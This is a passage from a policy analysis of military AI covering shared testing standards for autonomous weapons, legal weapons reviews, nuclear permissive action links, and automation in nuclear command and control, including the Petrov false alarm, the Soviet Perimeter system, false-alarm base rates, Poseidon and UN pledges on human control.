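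None of the 22 practices sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials. An army could therefore follow all of them and still field a weapon that another army would consider unsafe. The practices are also not binding, but they show that Chinese and American specialists can agree on what a competent test involves, which their governments have not done publicly.

Other unofficial talks have produced a glossary of AI terms, which China Daily dates to August 2024, and a draft code of conduct. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came from two years of consultations among Chinese, American and other experts. Ermert reported that some participants at the 2026 summit on military AI hoped for a shared database of incidents. Engineers could use such a database to improve their own tests by adding the conditions behind each failure. However,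 a navy would be reluctant to report a fault still present in its fleet.

### Exchanging methods of legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The obligation binds Russia and China but not the United States, India, Pakistan or Israel, which have not joined the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway and encourages others to do so, but, as CNAS notes, it does not share its reviews of specific weapons.

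States can share how they review weapons without sharing the results. Australia convened meetings for this purpose in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts at the Geneva meeting explained how their countries conduct reviews, with particular attention to autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Australia* describes a regional seminar on reviewing new weapons, with participants from 13 countries, including China, Japan, Pakistan and Vietnam. At the time, Australia and New Zealand were the only Asia-Pacific countries known to carry out such reviews. UNIDIR took a different approach, scheduling four workshops (listed by UNODA) for the GGE's session in August and September 2026, where delegates could work through realistic battlefield scenarios and the legal questions they raise.

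Stability would benefit most if rivals knew when a state repeats its review of a weapon. If a navy reviews a boat once and then updates its software for ten years, the review gives little assurance about how the boat behaves now. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes informal consultations in which a few participants objected that the GGE's draft only recommended reviews, testing and training when it should have required them.

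### Objections to shared standards

Military officers may object that standards reveal weaknesses. If a published test covers rain, dust and fog but not snow, an enemy will wonder how the weapon performs in snow. States can reduce this risk by sharing test procedures but keeping the results secret, and by adding secret trials. Secrecy works less well for behaviour standards, because rivals have to know them in detail and can therefore exploit them.

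Another objection is that armies will use safer weapons more readily. If testing makes a drone a tenth as likely to attack a wrong target, but its owner then uses it 20 times as often, the number of wrong attacks doubles. This could happen with peacetime patrols, because a government worried about accidents may keep its drone boats at home. The objection is weaker in a major war. Ukraine and Russia have bought huge numbers of drones because they need them, despite the drones' poor reliability.

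CNAS raises the related problem that sharing test methods, if it succeeds, will make a rival's weapons more effective in a deliberate attack as well as less prone to accidents. A government has to decide which danger is greater, and the answer depends partly on what it shares. A better test of target recognition helps a rival hit what it aims at, while a better abort function mainly helps it avoid attacks it does not want. A state that fears both dangers should therefore be much more willing to share ideas about the abort function.

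Campaigners worry instead that certification could legitimise weapons they want banned. The technical rules on mines that states adopted in 1996 did not prevent a ban, as many of those states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether a year later. But the United States then defended keeping self-destructing mines by arguing that they were safer. A treaty could limit this problem by stating that no test result makes a prohibited weapon lawful, and by applying test standards only to weapons in the second tier.

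### Nuclear safety locks as a precedent

The best argument for helping a rival with safety is self-interest, since a state may be the victim when its rival's weapon malfunctions. An official familiar with unofficial US-Chinese talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that Chinese participants had come to see discussing technical details as in their interest. One difficulty was that a state may be unable to prove that it destroyed something by accident.

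The United States acted on this reasoning during the Cold War. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, so they made the idea public while keeping the engineering secret. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech that December. In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

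The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but Soviet leaders distrusted their officers and had kept tight control of warheads from the start, so it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence that a state can share a safety idea with an enemy without much harm to itself than that sharing the idea will lead the enemy to adopt it. It also gives some support to the objection about safer weapons, since the locks made it easier for Washington to keep nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe.

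Nuclear locks were unusually suitable for sharing because McNaughton could explain the principle in a few sentences and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Abort commands, timers and rules for what a weapon does when it loses its communications link have similar advantages. Methods for making target recognition reliable are less suitable, because passing them on takes far more expertise and they make the weapon more effective.

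Cooperation that goes beyond exchanging ideas depends on politics. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began working together on civil nuclear safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. They opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July. The two countries are much closer to equal in military AI, so each would worry more about what the other might learn.

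A country offered a safety device also has reasons for caution. When the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. China's navy would have the same fear if it were offered American abort software, so it would probably adopt the idea but write its own code.

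## Nuclear command and control

Coded locks on warheads cannot stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning, so preventing that depends on the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Few governments openly defend letting a computer start a nuclear war. But governments disagree about how much other NC3 work software should be allowed to do, and how much to trust a promise of human control that rivals cannot verify.

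### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has five steps. In the United States, infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and radars detect the missile some minutes later. Officers judge whether the signals are real and brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president orders a launch, staff send a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check the codes and launch.

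A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. The other links in the chain take up part of that time, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

| Link | What happens now | What more automation could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites and radars report possible launches, largely automatically | Find fainter or unusual signals | Software misreads a pattern it has never met |
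| Assess | Officers compare sensors and look for errors | Merge all the data into one estimate within seconds | Officers no longer notice that two sensors disagree |
| Decide | The leader consults advisers and chooses | Propose options, or make the choice | The leader approves without questioning, or nobody decides |
| Transmit | Staff send a coded order | Route the order around damaged links | A mistaken or forged order spreads faster |
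| Launch | Crews check the order and carry it out | Fire on receipt of a valid code | No crew remains to query the order |

Some of this automation would make a crisis safer. Retaliation is more certain if orders can reach submarines after an attack, and better warning software could give leaders more time. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the optimists' hope that AI will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing large amounts of data quickly.

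### Launch authority and decision support

Most public promises concern launch authority, the power to order a nuclear strike, but AI is currently used mostly for decision support, where a person decides on the basis of what a machine presents. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" of interpreting large streams of data. Kimball worries that the speed of these systems will weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision. A president who picks one of three options in six minutes has launch authority, but whoever or whatever drew up the options also greatly influences the decision.

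In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN, a crude form of decision support, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression, so it tended to confirm that belief. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 review by a US intelligence advisory board, write that this bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. VRYAN could not launch weapons, so a pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control would not have applied to it.

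### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. Soviet investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

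The false alarm and Petrov's judgement are well documented, but exactly what he did is less clear. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command, but by his own account he telephoned his superiors to say the alarm was false. People also disagree about whether he prevented a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no leader would have considered launching on data from a single system. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. Moscow was tense at the time, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

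Petrov's case, which critics of automation often cite, only partly supports the view that people have judgement that machines lack. A program could apply the rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, if its designers had thought of it. Another officer on the same shift might have believed the alarm, and Petrov later said he had been only about 50 per cent sure. His case is better evidence for having someone in the chain who knows things the sensors do not measure and is allowed to doubt the sensors. Automation bias could remove that benefit even if the person stays.

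### How often an alarm is real

Petrov was right to be sceptical of an alarm even from good sensors, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance on a given day, and sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks but raise a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million days, the sensors would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

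| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| The basic example | 9 per cent |
| Sensors catch every attack | 9 per cent |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 50 per cent |
| A second sensor agrees, and is fooled by 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 91 per cent |
| A second sensor agrees, but is fooled by half of them | 16 per cent |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 91 per cent |
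| The same crisis also makes false alarms ten times as common | 50 per cent |

In the two rows with a second sensor, that sensor also catches 99 per cent of attacks.

These figures partly support the optimists, since software that made false alarms ten times rarer would help a great deal. But it would be hard to prove that the software had done so. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 days (820 years) without one. Engineers can run simulations instead, but they have no data from real nuclear attacks to base them on.

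A second sensor is a useful check only if it fails for different reasons than the first. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American warning command, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. Kimball quotes a 2021 American commission on AI that looked forward to "fusing multiple sensors and platforms" in military operations. If a program merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, one fault could corrupt both, and officers could not make the comparison that exposed the error in 1979.

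In the same example, a machine can also mislead a president who keeps full launch authority. A screen might display "99 per cent", meaning that the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks. The president could easily read it as the chance that missiles are on their way, which is 9 per cent.

In a crisis, an alarm is more credible if an attack has actually become more likely. But if leaders only think it has, perhaps because they misjudged a clash between drones at sea, they will give a false alarm more weight than it deserves. Their misjudgment can therefore make a warning error on land more dangerous, even if no autonomous weapon is connected to the nuclear forces.

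### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", came into service in the mid-1980s to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the leadership. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Soviet leaders or senior commanders switched the system on, probably during a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
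3. If the sensors found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, launch authority passed to officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Popular accounts of Perimeter often leave out the fourth step and describe a machine that would have launched a nuclear strike without human input. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous. Accounts differ over how much freedom the officers had to refuse to launch, and outsiders do not know how much of the process Russia has automated since. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

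Perimeter would probably satisfy a pledge that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, because officers made the final decision to launch. But those officers would have been underground, cut off from their government, with little evidence of a nuclear attack beyond the system's own report.

Moscow never announced Perimeter during the Cold War, so it can hardly have deterred Washington. It was more likely meant to reassure Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, and nothing would happen if the warning was false. This serious argument depends on Perimeter reacting to explosions instead of reports of missiles in flight. A system that launched on the alarms in the example above would have about a 31 per cent chance of starting a nuclear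 war by mistake within ten years.

### The case for automatic retaliation

In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, and an enemy might destroy the American command system before a president could give an order. An enemy would gain nothing by killing the president if retaliation were automatic.

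Automatic retaliation can discourage a deliberate first strike. In the earlier threshold example, an automatic system that raised the first striker's loss from 60 to 90 would raise the threshold for attacking from 60 to 90 per cent.

The argument against an automated launch system is that it could start a war that nobody chose. Even a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year means a 26 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years. Hackers might also trigger the system, or disable it just before an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups of experienced players learned of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack.

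States also have safer ways than automation to preserve their ability to retaliate if a leader is killed. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The instructions may be unwise, but a false sensor reading, such as one caused by sunlight on clouds, cannot trigger them, and a commander at sea has days to find out whether Britain has been destroyed. The argument for automation is stronger for a country without such submarines that fears losing its ability to retaliate in the first hour. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a computer, but an American president could not count on that.

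### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Automation might also help a state that wants to take something from its neighbours, by making its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to two drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because the other driver can see that he is unable to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat gives a state the same advantage.

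The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. This threat had two forms, one in which humans kept control and one in which Russia's AI would launch automatically once Russian warning systems detected NATO's attack. Members of the public read one form, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

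| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 11 per cent | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
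| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No, 39.1 against 38.5 per cent | Yes, support for defying it was about 9 points lower | Not significantly |

The first experiment told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The two later experiments omitted that statement, which made them harder tests. Explicit threats of either kind had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit nuclear threat.

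Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference amounts to only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, so the finding needs to be replicated. The study also included no Russians and did not test anyone in a real crisis.

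In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies also confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. A real government would have trouble verifying this. A threat to hand control to a computer might be a bluff, and a promise never to do so might be false.

### Poseidon, an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead

Russia's Poseidon is a giant torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. Putin presented it in March 2018 and announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run. According to Russian accounts, it has a range of around 10,000 kilometres, which would take about four days to cover at 100 kilometres an hour.

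Whether Poseidon is an autonomous weapon depends on its target. If officers aim it at a particular port, it steers itself for days but does not choose what to attack, so it would fall outside the GGE's characterisation. Putin also said in 2018 that it could attack groups of aircraft carriers. A carrier can move more than a thousand kilometres in a day, so a Poseidon launched from far away would need either updates on the ships' location or the ability to find them itself. If it found them itself, a machine would be selecting the target of a nuclear weapon. Outsiders do not know whether Poseidon has this ability.

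Poseidon also exposes a weakness in promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could order the launch personally, as every pledge requires, and agree to a ceasefire the next day, but recalling a torpedo deep under water might be impossible. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives within half an hour, before much can change. A useful rule for Poseidon would require it to disarm itself unless it received a fresh order at set intervals. Russia would object that an enemy could then save its own cities by cutting the communication link.

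Poseidon is less alarming as a weapon for retaliation. It is too slow for a disarming first strike on missile silos, and because it can evade missile defences, it could make Russia more confident in its second strike. The main danger is that Russia might send it out early in a crisis, before anyone has decided on nuclear war, and rely on software to keep it waiting.

### What governments have promised

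In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review that October made a similar commitment. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the same principle in narrower terms. In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the resolution's text and quotes the earlier pledges.

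| Commitment | Key wording | Links it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, from 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Assess to launch, and probably detect |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decide |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | All five |

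The British and French pledge includes the word "informing", so it covers decision support. The American and Chinese statement omits the word, so it would allow either country to let software judge whether an attack was under way, draft the options and recommend one, as long as a person approved the launch.

Resolution 80/23 is the broadest of the three. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. They include six of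 the nine states with nuclear weapons, and three of those six had already promised much of what the resolution asked for.

Britain and France can hardly have objected to human control itself, but they may have objected to the resolution's wording. It "demands" control where the earlier pledges were voluntary, and it covers satellites and communications links that have run largely automatically for decades. A published account of how a state supervises its command system might also help an enemy attack it. Nuclear-armed states may also have disliked the repeated references to eliminating their weapons. The United States had opposed the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised control, and it probably saw this one the same way. Abstaining was an easy option for governments that accepted the principle but not these additions, or that did not want to oppose a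 nuclear-armed ally. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, similarly describes rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the resolution's main limits.

The NPT's members discussed the question again at their review conference in April and May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that wording on human control had unusually broad support at first, including from the large group of non-aligned states, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called it unnecessary, and the chair's later drafts left it out. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts, so the episode is weak evidence about the other four nuclear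 powers in the treaty. The deletion had no legal effect because the conference, like the two before it, ended without an agreed document.

The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 parties to the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (WGAU, 2026), an Associated Press report. At a forum just before the meeting, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex technical systems as well as each other's intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

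### What a pledge nobody can verify is worth

No nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command system, so promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions depend on each state's self-interest. States will probably keep these promises, but the promises do little to reassure rivals because they commit states only to what they would do anyway.

The pledge is more effective against automated threats of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A dead hand can frighten an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, so a government that wanted to use one for blackmail would have to reveal that it had broken the pledge, and no inspector would be needed to detect the violation. The pledge therefore works best against blackmail, the most aggressive use of automation. It is least effective against a frightened government that automates its retaliation in secret, because that system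 would escape detection.

Schwartz and Horowitz name China, France, Britain and the United States as having made policy commitments on AI in nuclear command. Russia, which has Perimeter, and North Korea, which has a law on automatic strikes, are not on the list, though they are the governments most likely to automate a launch. A Russian statement that a human officer must approve any launch through Perimeter would be more useful than another American statement, and Russia could make it without changing anything if the usual description of the system is correct.

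Promises about decision-support software would need to be more detailed. A state could promise to show its leaders satellite and radar data separately, to require agreement between two kinds of sensor before software recommends any response, and to display how often past alarms were false. It could describe these rules publicly without revealing its code, much as McNaughton described nuclear locks in 1962. A rival could not confirm that the state followed the rules, but it might copy them, and each side would benefit if the other had fewer false alarms.

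A rule on nuclear launch ought to be easier to agree than limits on conventional autonomous weapons, because it involves only nine states and does not require armies to give up weapons they are using or anyone to define a drone. The 2024 statement supports this view, since Washington and Beijing have put nothing comparable in writing about conventional weapons. The voting on 1 December 2025 is evidence against it. Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes in favour, while the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons received 164, with only six against. Britain and France neither opposed the latter nor abstained.

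The difference arose because the resolution on autonomous weapons mostly encouraged more talks, while resolution 80/23 made demands about nuclear-armed states' most secret systems. A rule that a person must decide on nuclear use is probably the easiest in this field to agree on. Extending it to each further step in nuclear command and control makes it more useful but gives nuclear-armed states another reason to refuse it.

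### After New START

States have to rely more on pledges about human control since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. A working paper for the NPT conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), noted that nuclear-weapon states now have no legally binding, verifiable agreement on the size or deployment of their arsenals. Some of the treaty's practical value had already been lost, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

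The end of the caps could still increase the pressure to act on a doubtful alarm. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles, each carrying one warhead but able to carry up to three. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it would have to use 800 warheads today to destroy 400. If each missile carried three, the same 800 would destroy 1,200. Putting more warheads on each missile therefore increases both what an attacker gains by striking first and what the defender loses by waiting to see whether a warning is real. If the military plan depends on launching within minutes, a human in the chain has little chance to question the alarm as Petrov did.

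New START also prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to verify the treaty. A conventional war could now damage the warning system in several ways, including drone attacks on radars. In the example above, losing the second sensor would remove the check that raised confidence in a true alarm from 9 to 91 per cent and exposed most false alarms.

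The 1971 accord on nuclear accidents, which still applies, requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. If an American autonomous drone hit a Russian warning radar by mistake, the accord would oblige Russia to report the interference and give the United States a chance to explain it. China has no such agreement with the United States.
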